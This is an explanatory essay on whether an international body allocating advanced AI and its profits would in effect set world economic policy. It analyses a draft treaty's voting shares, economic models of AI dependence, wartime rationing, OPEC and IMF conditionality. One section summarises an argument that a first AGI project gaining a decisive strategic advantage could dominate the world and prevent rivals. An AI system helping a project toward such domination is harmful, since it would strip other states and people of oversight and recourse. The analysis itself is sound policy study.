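# Deciding Who Gets Advanced AI and Its Wealth: Allocation as Global Economic Governance

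## What would a body that allocates advanced AI and its profits decide?

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would put the most capable systems under a single organisation, usually an international consortium. This organisation would decide which countries may use the systems and how to share the profits. One argument is that it would in effect set economic policy for the world, whatever the wording of its charter. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the organisation would have to decide each year.

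The stakes come from a forecast that AI will become transformative, meaning able to do most economically valuable work, so that its use changes output and incomes across whole economies. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) compares the arrival of such AI to another industrial revolution and mentions soaring output alongside plummeting wages as one possible outcome. Developers train and run frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, on very large numbers of specialised chips, which supply computing power, or compute. Most users reach a model over a network, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Access therefore means having permission and the practical ability to use an AI system, usually over a network connection that its operator can close.

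An allocating body decides who may use advanced AI, on what terms, and who receives the income from it. No single body does this for the world today. Companies and the governments that regulate them make these decisions piecemeal. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that in January 2025 three leading developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all withheld their models from Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that the G7 group of rich democracies was discussing "trusted partner" access to American models.

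In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed giving one consortium the sole right to train AI above a set amount of compute, with a moratorium for everyone else. They expected its first products to be scientific breakthroughs, which can be shared with one more country at almost no cost. Profits would come later, once general-purpose systems could automate a large fraction of paid tasks. The consortium would distribute both "equitably" among its signatories. The proposal calls for a mechanism to do this but gives no formula for the division.

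### What there is to share

Benefit sharing covers deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI across countries by sharing resources, access or money. Dennis and colleagues concede that such efforts may prove redundant, since prices fall and people in most countries can already download capable models. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues instead that the infrastructure needed to run advanced AI is unevenly spread and that, if the technology is as important as its developers expect, partnerships with states and international organisations can do more than markets alone. Wiaterek and Snoeij distrust the word "sharing" because it may make dependency sound kinder than it is.

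The report by Dennis and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sorts the schemes by what they give recipients. One category is resources, the inputs to AI: compute, skilled people, data, and information about how to train models. A country with enough of them can build its own systems, or adapt existing ones to its languages, crops and diseases. It needs all of them together, because chips are of little use without engineers, and engineers may emigrate. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Donors can withdraw some resources more easily than others. Chips they have shipped and datasets they have published are hard to take back, but a provider that rents out compute over the internet can have it "granted, adjusted, or withdrawn as needed".

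Access to finished models lets a ministry or a start-up build a medical or farming application without paying to develop the model itself. If the model sits behind an API, its operator can limit use, raise the price or cut off access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's permission, so the model is practically impossible to recall, though running it still takes compute. Poor connectivity and price can also limit who uses an API. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. At January 2025 prices, a month of moderate API use cost around $18, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia, while noting that such prices were falling fast.

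Money is the most flexible of the three, because a government can spend it on AI or on hospitals. It might come from taxes on AI companies, from a global fund, or from a public body that buys shares along the AI supply chain and pays out the dividends abroad. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The payer cannot easily recover money that has been spent, but it can stop later payments or never start them. Foreign aid gives some reason to worry about this, since in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income. A shareholding looks safer than a yearly gift, unless the company's rules let someone cancel the shares.

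Safety gives providers a reason to prefer forms of access they can revoke. An API operator can watch for misuse and block it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot. Dennis and colleagues recommend controlled access for this reason, but also warn that the same control leaves a country that has come to rely on the access open to threats of disconnection.

### A draft treaty

Most proposals of this kind contain few numbers. An exception is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to very advanced AI. It ends with a treaty drafted in plain English for a body named "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The draft defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all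 economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, which is a higher bar than transformative AI. The author calls the proposal tentative, expects it to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and does not currently plan to continue the research. The arrangement is explicitly interim, and definitive terms would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

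The United States would hold 52% of the equity. Eight other founding members (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. The treaty would reserve another 10% for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, and China would be among those invited to join. Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to participate, and admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

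A non-member country must stay in good standing to receive benefits. It must verifiably not have tried to train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the body's permission, and it must not have engaged in cyber attacks or "other aggressive action" against members. A country in good standing receives a fraction of the profits, may buy API access to the models that the body chooses to offer, and may trade for new products developed by AI. It is also promised that nobody will use the technology to violate its sovereignty and that it will get a "fair share of newly-valuable resources". The draft lists the ability to buy frontier chips among the extra benefits of full membership.

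A country that fails either test loses all of these benefits and is "cut out of any AI-related trade". The draft does not define that phrase, so the penalty would become heavier as AI helps to produce a larger share of goods and services.

The training test already looks out of date. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A country could therefore build a model of that class with a tenth of the permitted compute and stay in good standing. Three years earlier, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ and foresaw that the consortium would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. Forethought's draft likewise lets the body change its threshold over time, and each change would affect which countries'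 AI programmes need permission.

The benefits for outsiders serve a security purpose as well as a charitable one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that countries left out of the project might otherwise steal the models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack data centres. It also raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI began to improve itself very quickly and left every rival behind. The argument about economic policy does not depend on that possibility, because it concerns a body that stays within its charter and only allocates.

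### Who would carry the votes

Votes are proportional to equity. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote, and all others need a simple majority. If every share votes, the United States, with 52%, can pass or block any ordinary decision alone. It can also block any major decision, because everyone else holds only 48%. To pass a major decision, it needs another 14.7 points. The other founders' 15 points would be enough, but only by a third of a point, so if almost any one of them refused, the United States would have to seek votes from later buyers. The 10% reserve would not be enough by itself.

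However, companies and individuals may buy equity but get no vote. The draft has no rule on whether the reserve votes, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that the reserve does not. If non-voting shares are left out of the count, the American percentage rises, reaching two-thirds (52/78) once 22 of the 100 points are non-voting.

| Shares that vote | Points counted | US share of the vote | Points the US needs from others for two-thirds |
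|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserve | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except the reserve and 12 points bought by companies | 78 | 66.7% | none |
| All except 23 points bought by companies | 77 | 67.5% | none |

The last of these figures, 67.5%, is also the United States' starting share of the vote if the reserve has votes and unsold equity has none. Before the body sells any of the 23%, only 77 points have owners. The United States would fall below two-thirds only after other governments had bought more than one point.

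In its summary of the plan, Forethought says major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would then need five partners however the shares were divided. The treaty text does not include this condition. Without it, in the cases in the lower half of the table, the United States could pass a major decision even if every other member opposed it.

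The draft treaty classes a ruling on whether a non-member is in good standing as a major decision, which the United States can veto. It does not settle whether non-members have good standing until a vote removes it or need a vote to obtain it. In the first case, an American veto can protect a friendly country that breaks the rules. In the second, it can keep out a country that has passed both tests.

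### The decisions of an ordinary year

A body like this would need a treaty to found it. It would then have to make regular, smaller decisions, most of them familiar to any utility company. At least six would come up every year.

- Price: what a country pays for use of the models, and whether every country pays the same. Forethought's summary offers "cheap" access to countries in good standing, while the treaty text has only the ability to purchase it. A uniform price weighs very unevenly. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. The draft leaves price open.
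- Quantity: how much use each country may buy, and how much compute the body keeps back from customers in order to train its next model. This is open too.
- Priority in shortage: whose requests wait when there are more of them than the data centres can handle. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page carries an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. The draft has no rule for a queue.
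- Permitted uses: whether a buyer may turn the models to policing, say, or to running a state bank. The draft answers in part. It excludes models that could help rogue actors make new bioweapons, and it requires a two-thirds vote on constraints on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave. It does not deal with particular industries or government functions.
- Eligibility: which countries may buy at all. The draft is at its most definite here, with two tests and a voting rule, although "aggressive action" could cover a great deal.
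- Division of profits: who gets how much. Equity fixes the proportions. The draft has no rule on how much profit to pay out and how much to spend on further training runs, which the author would like to see three or even ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

Price, quantity and priority are also missing from the treaty's list of major decisions. The list begins with the word "include", so a later drafter could add them. As drafted, a simple majority decides everything not on the list, and the United States holds that majority. This is deliberate, at least in outline. The introduction to the wider project, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), says other countries would influence a small number of decisions while the United States would "call the shots day to day". Under the draft, those day-to-day decisions would include what a hospital in a non-member country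 pays to use the models and whether its requests wait behind those of an American bank.

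## When does allocating AI amount to setting economic policy?

An electricity company sets prices, cuts off some customers in a shortage and pays dividends, yet nobody calls it a government. The claim that an allocating body would run the world's economic policy therefore needs more than a list of its decisions. It rests on four premises:

1. AI becomes an input to most production, as electricity is now.
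2. The body controls the supply of advanced AI, and its customers have no close substitute.
3. The body decides each country's share and terms, and does not simply sell to whoever pays most.
4. Governments change their policies in order to keep their access.

The claim that allocating AI amounts to setting economic policy can mean three things. In the mildest version, the allocating body determines incomes, because a country with more AI produces more and a country with more shares earns more. In a stronger version, the body can induce governments to change their policies. In the strongest, it has the final say, so a government that disagrees has to give way. De facto economic governance means shaping countries' economic policies and outcomes in practice, without formal authority to do so. It covers influence over incomes and policies but does not require the final say.

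To determine incomes, the body must control AI and decide who gets how much, and AI must matter for output. The body does not need anyone to obey it, because halving a country's quota makes that country poorer even if its government ignores the body.

To induce policy changes, a body must also be able to make access to AI depend on what governments do, and governments must respond. But AI would not have to be an input to most production. A government weighs what it would lose without access against what it would lose by giving way, and needing AI for one vital use, such as running the power grid, could be enough to make it give way.

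The body has the final say only if all four premises are true. The list leaves out a fifth requirement, that no state can overrule the body, replace it or retaliate hard enough to make it back down.

### How much output depends on AI

A production function is an equation that gives the output an economy gets from its inputs. The Cobb-Douglas form, a textbook standard, is

Y = B · X^s · Z^(1−s)

where Y is output, X is AI use, Z stands for everything else (people, buildings, other machines) and B is overall productivity. If firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, s equals the share of national income that goes on AI. Halving AI use while everything else stays the same multiplies output by 0.5^s. Output then falls by 3.4% if AI's share is 0.05, by 18.8% if it is 0.3 and by 42.6% if it is 0.8.

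These figures depend on how easily firms can replace one input with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms shift from one input towards another when their relative price changes by 1%. In Cobb-Douglas it is always 1. A more general formula lets it vary:

Y = B · [s·X^ρ + (1−s)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with an elasticity of 1/(1−ρ)

If X and Z both equal 1 before the cut, halving AI use has these effects:

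| How easily other inputs replace AI | Loss at a share of 0.05 | Loss at 0.3 | Loss at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 2.5% | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| Elasticity of 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.4% | 18.8% | 42.6% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 4.8% | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| Elasticity of 0.1 | 30.5% | 42.9% | 48.7% |
| Not at all | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Suppose a hospital uses AI for all its diagnosis, scheduling and ordering, and nobody there can do these jobs any other way. If the hospital loses half its AI, half its doctors and beds will stand idle, even if AI made up only 5% of its costs. Spending on AI can therefore understate how much depends on it. Once most of a country's income goes to AI, it matters much less how easily other inputs can replace it, because the economy has little else to use instead.

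A complete cut-off would be worse, but the Cobb-Douglas formula can't predict its effect. The formula gives zero output without AI, however small AI's share, yet economies functioned without AI until very recently.

Energy provides a real comparison. *What if?* (2022), a study of the German economy from the months after Russia invaded Ukraine, estimated that losing all Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's GDP by between 0.5% and 3% in the short run. Its appendix explains that the size of the loss depends on how important the input is to production and how easily it can be replaced. Writing on VoxEU, the same economists added that the loss depends heavily on how long firms have to adjust, and that some substitution is always possible, even in the short run. The table's bottom row is therefore a limit that a whole economy would be unlikely to reach.

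Even the smallest Cobb-Douglas loss, 3.4%, exceeds the top of the German range. A government might well concede on some policy to avoid a loss that large, long before AI did most of the work. AI's importance to most production is still a forecast. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) described AI's economic effects outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing as disappointing so far.

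### An economy that runs on compute

The case for a very large AI share comes from models of full automation. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo works out where an economy ends up once AI can do all economically valuable work. He is an economist at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic.

In Restrepo's model, people, compute or both together can do any kind of work. Once AGI exists, a finite amount of compute can replace an hour of any human work, though that amount may be vast for a therapist. Compute keeps growing while the number of people does not. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay constant without limiting growth in the rest of the economy. Energy production and science are likely bottlenecks, and arts and hospitality may be supplementary.

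Since the supply of people is fixed, the economy must eventually put compute into every bottleneck. If all work is bottleneck work, output then becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is compute, H is human work measured by the compute it would take to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, labour and compute could multiply each other's effect. Afterwards they simply add up. A worker earns the value of the compute that the worker saves, and labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, 10²¹ for all the world's computers today and perhaps 10⁵⁴ in the very long run. At the upper figure for the brain, ten billion people would amount to 10²⁸.

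This economy belongs in the top row of the table because compute and people are perfect substitutes. If compute earns 90% of income, halving compute cuts output by 45%. Restrepo's model doesn't include countries. If it were applied to them, each country's output would depend mainly on its compute quota, so a body that set the quotas would come close to setting national incomes.

In the same model, exclusion can do only limited harm. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so total wages cannot fall below their old level. A country that lost all access would return to its earlier standard of living if it still had the skills and equipment it used before. The argument holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone has to compete for it with the AGI economy.

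Quotas would also affect automation and wages, which are usually the concern of labour ministries and parliaments. Restrepo finds that if scarce compute limits automation, it proceeds gradually, total wages rise throughout, and each group's wages move without sudden jumps. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, a breakthrough can lower a group's wages overnight. The body could influence which path a country's workers follow by giving the country too little compute or a generous supply.

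How much compute to reserve for research is a decision about economic growth. When AI does scientific research as well as other work, the long-run growth rate of output equals the growth rate of compute multiplied by (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Restrepo derives the best share of compute for research, which depends partly on a value judgement about how much weight to give people who will be richer than anyone alive now. With compute growing 10% a year, a β of 1 and a 1% yearly discount on future wellbeing, the best share is about 48% if doubling people's consumption halves the value of a little extra consumption, and about 24% if it cuts that value to a quarter.

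### The effects of a rule before it applies

An allocation rule, a stated criterion or formula that fixes each party's share, can move an economy before there is anything to allocate. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to replace all human labour on some uncertain date. On that date productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and the income that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI that replaces them. Each household receives AI labour in proportion to

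(its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's wealth affects the amount of AI labour it gets. When λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. When λ is 1, a household twice as rich as its neighbour gets twice as much. It gets four times as much when λ is 2, and sixteen times as much when λ is 4.

Maresca took the likely arrival dates from two sources, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose forecasts put more weight on an early date. The model gives these interest rates for the first year in which people hold such expectations:

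| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Interest rates rise because a household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth. Only capital counts towards that share, not money lent out, so lenders ask for extra interest to make up for the share they lose. Each household saves more to get ahead of the others, but because they all do so, their relative positions do not change and everyone has consumed less for nothing. The extra saving lowers the return on capital while interest rates stay high. On Cotra's dates, making wealth count (a λ of 1 instead of 0) adds 6.8 percentage points to the one-year rate. Raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only one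 more point.

The sizes of the effects are hard to believe. Households in the model save around 80% of output at first, which Maresca calls extreme. The model also assumes that all households are identical and share the forecasters' beliefs. The direction of the effect is more plausible, and the effect requires only that people believe in the rule.

Governments could respond similarly. If they expected shares to depend on the number of data centres in their country on a certain date, they would have a reason to build data centres that nobody otherwise needed. Dividing shares by population would give them no such reason. Forethought's draft treaty has mixed incentives because it divides its reserve partly by population but sells other shares, which favours rich countries.

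### Steel, oil and chip-making machines

The United States had something like an allocating body during the Second World War. In November 1942 the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of war industry, adopted the Controlled Materials Plan to ration steel, copper and aluminium. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how it worked. Seven agencies, among them the War Department and the Navy, told the Board how much metal they needed, and a committee cut the requests to fit the supply. Each agency divided its allotment among its contractors, who passed allotment numbers with their orders down the chain to the mills. Anyone who cheated risked a fine of $10,000 and a year in prison.

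The committee also divided metal between countries. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) lists the Office of Lend-Lease Administration and the Board of Economic Warfare among the claimants, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution* explains that these two agencies requested metal for export to Allies and friendly powers. All claimants had to fit their programmes to what they received. In the last quarter of 1943, they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel and got 16.9 million.

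*Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history, describes the whole industrial economy as "steered by taking control of these few key materials as a rudder". This is about the closest historical parallel to the argument about AI. The same account also describes shipyards that could have plenty of steel but too few valves or motors, because the plan did not cover components. The Board had to schedule component production separately, and other agencies controlled prices and manpower.

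Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that the plan steered much. When it became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. In that quarter the agencies passed on only 93.2% of their carbon steel allotments to contractors, which would be surprising if steel had been very scarce. They conclude that supply had largely caught up with demand by then, and that markets had done much of the coordinating. A rationing body has this sort of power only while what it rations is scarce.

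The plan also gave claimants more freedom than its predecessor, under which the Board had tried to allot materials plant by plant. An agency given a total amount of steel could choose between tanks and trucks. An allocating body could do the same with AI, giving each government a total and letting it divide that between hospitals and factories. The body would then decide how large a national economy could be but have much less control over what that economy did. The Board didn't have the final say either. It answered to the President, who came within hours of replacing its chairman in February 1943.

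OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, is an international case. In 1973 its Arab members cut production and placed an embargo on the United States and the Netherlands, among others. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months, and most importing countries went into recession. Japan and the members of the European Community also changed policy, issuing statements more favourable to the Arab side in the conflict with Israel. OPEC could restrict the world's supply, but oil companies rerouted their tankers, so the market largely decided which buyers went short and the embargo hurt its targets little more than anyone else.

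High prices then attracted competitors. Oil from the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico reached the market, buyers used less, and OPEC's share of world production fell from around half in 1973 to under a third in 1985. Prices collapsed the next year. A body that allocated AI through an API could single out a customer more easily than OPEC could, because an API account is harder to transfer than an oil shipment is to reroute. It is less certain how long that body could keep competitors out.

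ASML, a Dutch company, is the strongest case of control over supply. It is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the patterns on the most advanced chips, and chipmakers cannot make the best AI chips without them. Yet ASML does not govern the world economy. It sells its machines for money and does not require buyers to follow any economic programme. It does not even choose all its own customers, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept these machines out of China since 2019. States hold the power to refuse sales, and the United States has some of this power because ASML's light source comes from California.

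A chip factory keeps the machines it has bought. If ASML refuses its next order, expansion suffers, but current production continues at least until a machine needs repair. Access to AI over a network is more like electricity, because work that depends on it stops the same day the supplier cuts it off. A monopoly over a service could therefore apply pressure much faster than a monopoly over equipment.

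### Means, ends and some ways out

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), a book against central planning, the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument that control of means is control of ends. People who lose income, he argued, can give up whatever matters least to them, but an authority that hands out the means directly has to decide which wishes go unmet. If it controls all the means, it must rank everyone's ends. Makovi (2016), in *The Freedom of the Prices*, reads Hayek as treating economic liberty as fundamental and political liberty as secondary. On that reading, a vote in an allocating body would do little to make up for a country's loss of the choice of how to use its AI.

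Hayek's argument applies most strongly to rules about permitted uses. Cutting a country's AI quota by a tenth makes the country poorer but leaves its government to decide what to give up, whereas an allocating body that supplies AI for hospitals but refuses it for a state bank makes that decision itself. Hayek contrasted such choices with formal rules, whose makers cannot know which particular people they will help. An allocating body would deal with fewer than 200 countries, so its members could usually tell in advance which countries a rule would favour.

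His argument has a gap when it comes to AI. It is about an authority that controls all the means, but an allocating body would control only one, however important. Others would still control land, minerals, workers and ordinary machines.

The body could also auction access and let any government or firm bid, so nobody would have to judge which country deserved more. That would remove most of its power to favour or punish particular customers. It would still choose how much to sell, and so affect the price, as OPEC does. The proceeds would still go to the shareholders, and access would go to those who could pay. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that prices reflect property rights and market power as well as scarcity, so an input can be expensive because somebody has a monopoly on it. An auction would weaken the claim about policy changes more than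 the claim about incomes.

Other inputs may also turn out to matter more than AI. Growiec and colleagues expect the slowest-growing essential input to be the physical capital that AI needs, such as chips and robots, and its share of income to rise towards 100%. In their model, AI cannot produce anything without machines to act through. If they are right, a body that controlled AI models but not the hardware would control the less valuable of the two. The body in Forethought's draft treaty would have some control over both, since the right to buy frontier chips would be a benefit of membership. Ruan adds that energy, land and minerals may also stay scarce. A country with plenty of energy could then use it to bargain, at least until AI helped others produce more, which Restrepo thinks is likely.

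Governments could still use taxes to change who benefits from AI. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality in an automated economy include taxing capital to fund a universal basic income and giving everyone a share of the capital itself. Such policies are easier for a country whose residents own the AI. Suppose a country spends 30% of its output on AI from abroad. A 20% tax on those payments would recover 6% of output, provided that the supplier neither raised its price nor stopped selling, but a supplier without competitors could do either. Treaties also commonly exempt international organisations from national taxes, so governments might be unable to tax a consortium's profits at all.

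How much a government could tax AI would depend on what it could get elsewhere if it refused the terms offered. If it had a good second supplier, it could tax the first much as it taxes any importer. Otherwise, it would have to negotiate its AI tax rate with the allocating body, along with the other terms.

### World government by another route

Forethought's argument about world government starts instead with control over the AI itself. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides what its systems should obey and, by default, what the systems built by those systems should obey. If AI then improves itself very quickly, the project gains what Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete domination of the world. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else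 from developing comparable AI. Forethought describes these examples as speculative. The outcome would depend on how fast AI improved, for how long, and how much the project could do without outsiders.

Other states might be able to stop the project by threatening war, or by refusing to supply parts for chip-making until it handed over its models' trained parameters. Forethought thinks this is less likely to work against a consortium, which would have more military power and whose members might together cover the whole chip supply chain. But the founders in Forethought's draft treaty do not include Taiwan, which produces most cutting-edge chips.

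In the argument from allocation, dependence on AI could build up over decades, as dependence on oil did, while every army stayed as strong as before. Governments would comply because they judged refusal too damaging, and a country that judged otherwise could still refuse. In Forethought's scenario, the project could use force, so it would hardly matter whether governments chose to comply. The first situation could also lead to the second, if a body that began by rationing AI later gained such a large military lead that no state could overrule it. Until then, a country could escape its dependence by finding another supplier, whereas a project with a decisive advantage could prevent other suppliers from emerging.

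## How did lending make the IMF and the World Bank makers of national policy?

The argument about allocation assumes that governments would change their policies to keep their access to AI. Governments have long changed policies to get loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which grew out of the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. Economists use the term conditionality for making money or access depend on whether the recipient adopts or keeps certain policies. Neither the IMF nor the World Bank can pass laws or set taxes in a member country, but by the late 1990s both attached conditions to their loans about which companies a government should sell, how its legal system should work and how much it should pay its employees.

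### Two lenders and their charters

The IMF lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency. Their countries have a balance-of-payments problem, which means they cannot get money on affordable terms to pay for their imports and foreign debts. Under the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, loans should help members correct these problems without measures "destructive of national or international prosperity". The Articles also require "adequate safeguards" for the money, because borrowers have to repay it so that the IMF can lend it to others.

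The World Bank lends for development. One arm borrows on bond markets and lends mainly to middle-income governments, and another gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest. The founders had dams, roads and power stations in mind, and the Bank's articles restrict its lending to specific projects "except in special circumstances". The articles also forbid the Bank and its officers to interfere in a member's political affairs or to base decisions on anything but economic considerations, including the member's political character. The IMF's Articles contain no such general ban, although since 1978 they have required the Fund to respect members' domestic social and political policies when it monitors their exchange rates.

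Votes in both organisations depend largely on money. Each IMF member pays in a subscription, its quota, which determines most of its votes and limits how much it can borrow. Buira's *The Governance of the International Monetary Fund* put the American share of the vote at 17.16% in 2001, and it is still about 16.5%. That share lets the United States alone veto any decision that needs 85% of the vote, including a change to the IMF's Articles of Agreement, but not a loan, which needs only a simple majority. Forethought's draft AI treaty, by contrast, would let the United States decide ordinary business by itself.

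Borrowing countries have less influence at the IMF than one would expect from their number. Buira, a former executive director of the IMF, wrote that 42 African countries shared two seats on its Executive Board, which approves loans. They gained a third in 2024. Directors from borrowing countries also hesitated to challenge the staff, who prepared those countries' requests for money. When Buira wrote, no industrial country had borrowed for over twenty years. The IMF had begun as a credit cooperative whose members all expected to borrow occasionally, but by then creditors set the terms and debtors accepted them. Iceland, Greece, Ireland and Portugal have borrowed since, but most rich countries still do not expect to.

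### How a conditional loan works

An IMF programme usually lasts between one and four years. The IMF's *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024) and *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016) describe most of the process, which normally runs as follows:

1. A government asks for a loan and states that it has, or may soon have, a balance-of-payments need.
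2. IMF staff discuss with the finance ministry and central bank how large the problem is, how much to lend and which policies should change. The government sets out the agreed policies in a Letter of Intent, which is formally its own document, although IMF staff help to draft it.
3. The government carries out any prior actions, the measures it must complete before the Board will approve the loan.
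4. The Board approves the programme and releases the first instalment.
5. Every three or six months, staff compare the government's results with the conditions and often agree new ones. If the Board completes this review, it releases the next instalment.
6. A government that has missed a binding condition must ask the Board for a waiver. The Board may grant it, or the review may stall until the government catches up. If the two sides cannot agree, the programme lapses and the remaining money stays with the IMF.

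Paying a loan in instalments lets the IMF enforce its conditions. A government that received the whole loan at once could then abandon its promises, and the IMF would have to hope for repayment. The IMF describes conditionality as a commitment tool for this reason. Its approval also helps bring in money from other lenders, who can see that the IMF is checking whether the government keeps its promises.

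The two main kinds of conditions are quantitative conditions, which set a number, such as a ceiling on government borrowing, and structural conditions, which specify a reform, such as the sale of a state company. Since May 2009, most structural conditions have been benchmarks, which a government can miss without needing a waiver. Staff and the Board then have discretion to decide case by case where no rule fixes the answer.

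Pakistan's current $7 billion programme contains most of these features. The Standard's *IMF Unveils New Structural Benchmarks for Pakistan* (2026) reported that the IMF required parliament that year to approve a budget "in line with IMF staff agreement". At an earlier review, Pakistan had missed two benchmarks, and the IMF proposed new dates for them, according to IMF documents quoted by Business Recorder. Pakistan's finance ministry objected to calling that review's measures new conditions, telling Dawn that many of them extended reforms the government had already begun.

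The Flexible Credit Line lets a few countries with strong records borrow without later conditions. They must qualify beforehand, and those with two-year arrangements have their qualification checked after one year. Good standing in Forethought's draft treaty would work similarly, because a country that stayed eligible would not need to negotiate a programme.

### From the size of the deficit to the details of tax

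For roughly its first four decades, the IMF followed what its officials called the doctrine of economic neutrality. Its loan conditions dealt almost entirely with budget deficits, the supply of money and credit, and the exchange rate. A government might have to reduce its deficit by 3% of GDP, but it could choose to raise income tax, shrink the army or end a subsidy. Jacques Polak, a former head of the IMF's research department, wrote in 1991 that these choices had been the government's responsibility. The War Production Board had similarly let wartime agencies decide how to use their steel.

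This neutrality applied only to means. A government that must halve its deficit within a year will probably have to cut something its voters value, even if nobody tells it what to cut.

The IMF moved away from this doctrine in the 1980s. Many developing countries could no longer pay their foreign debts, and several had already cut their deficits once without recovering. The United States pressed the IMF to demand reforms meant to speed up economic growth. In 1986 the IMF created the Structural Adjustment Facility, a loan scheme for poor countries built around such reforms. Governments agreed to sell state companies, lower tariffs and deregulate prices. In the 1990s the IMF lent to countries that were leaving communism and had to build a tax system and a banking sector almost from nothing. The number of loan conditions in force reached 143 in Russia in 1998 and 148 in Ukraine in 1999.

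The IMF next turned to governance, and Buira notes that its Board adopted a guidance note on the subject in 1997. In January 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia promised the IMF that it would dismantle a clove-trading monopoly run by a son of President Suharto. The clove trade had little to do with Indonesia's shortage of dollars, but many investors distrusted the country's economy partly because of favours to the president's family.

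Criticism that the IMF ignored the poor helped to give it a say in countries' social budgets. A 1987 study by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, linked rapid cuts in public spending with harm to people's welfare. The IMF eventually responded with a new type of condition, a minimum level of spending on health, education and other social programmes. Until 1997, fewer than 10% of IMF programmes had any condition on poverty, but from 2012 about 70% did.

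Even on taxation, an old concern of the IMF, the conditions became more specific. Early programmes set a target for total revenue, while later ones shaped the design of taxes, including value-added tax. Pension conditions also became more specific in Romania, whose programme included a 15% pension cut and later retirement. Romania's constitutional court struck the measures down in 2010. Kentikelenis and colleagues report that the reform package returned a few months later and passed despite the president's objections. This time parliament's approval was a "prior action", a step required before the IMF would release funds.

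### How governance became an economic matter at the World Bank

At first, the World Bank read its ban on politics strictly. In 1965 the United Nations General Assembly asked international agencies to stop helping Portugal, which was fighting to keep its African colonies, and South Africa, because of apartheid. The Bank replied that its articles did not allow it to consider such political matters, and it approved loans to both countries in 1966.

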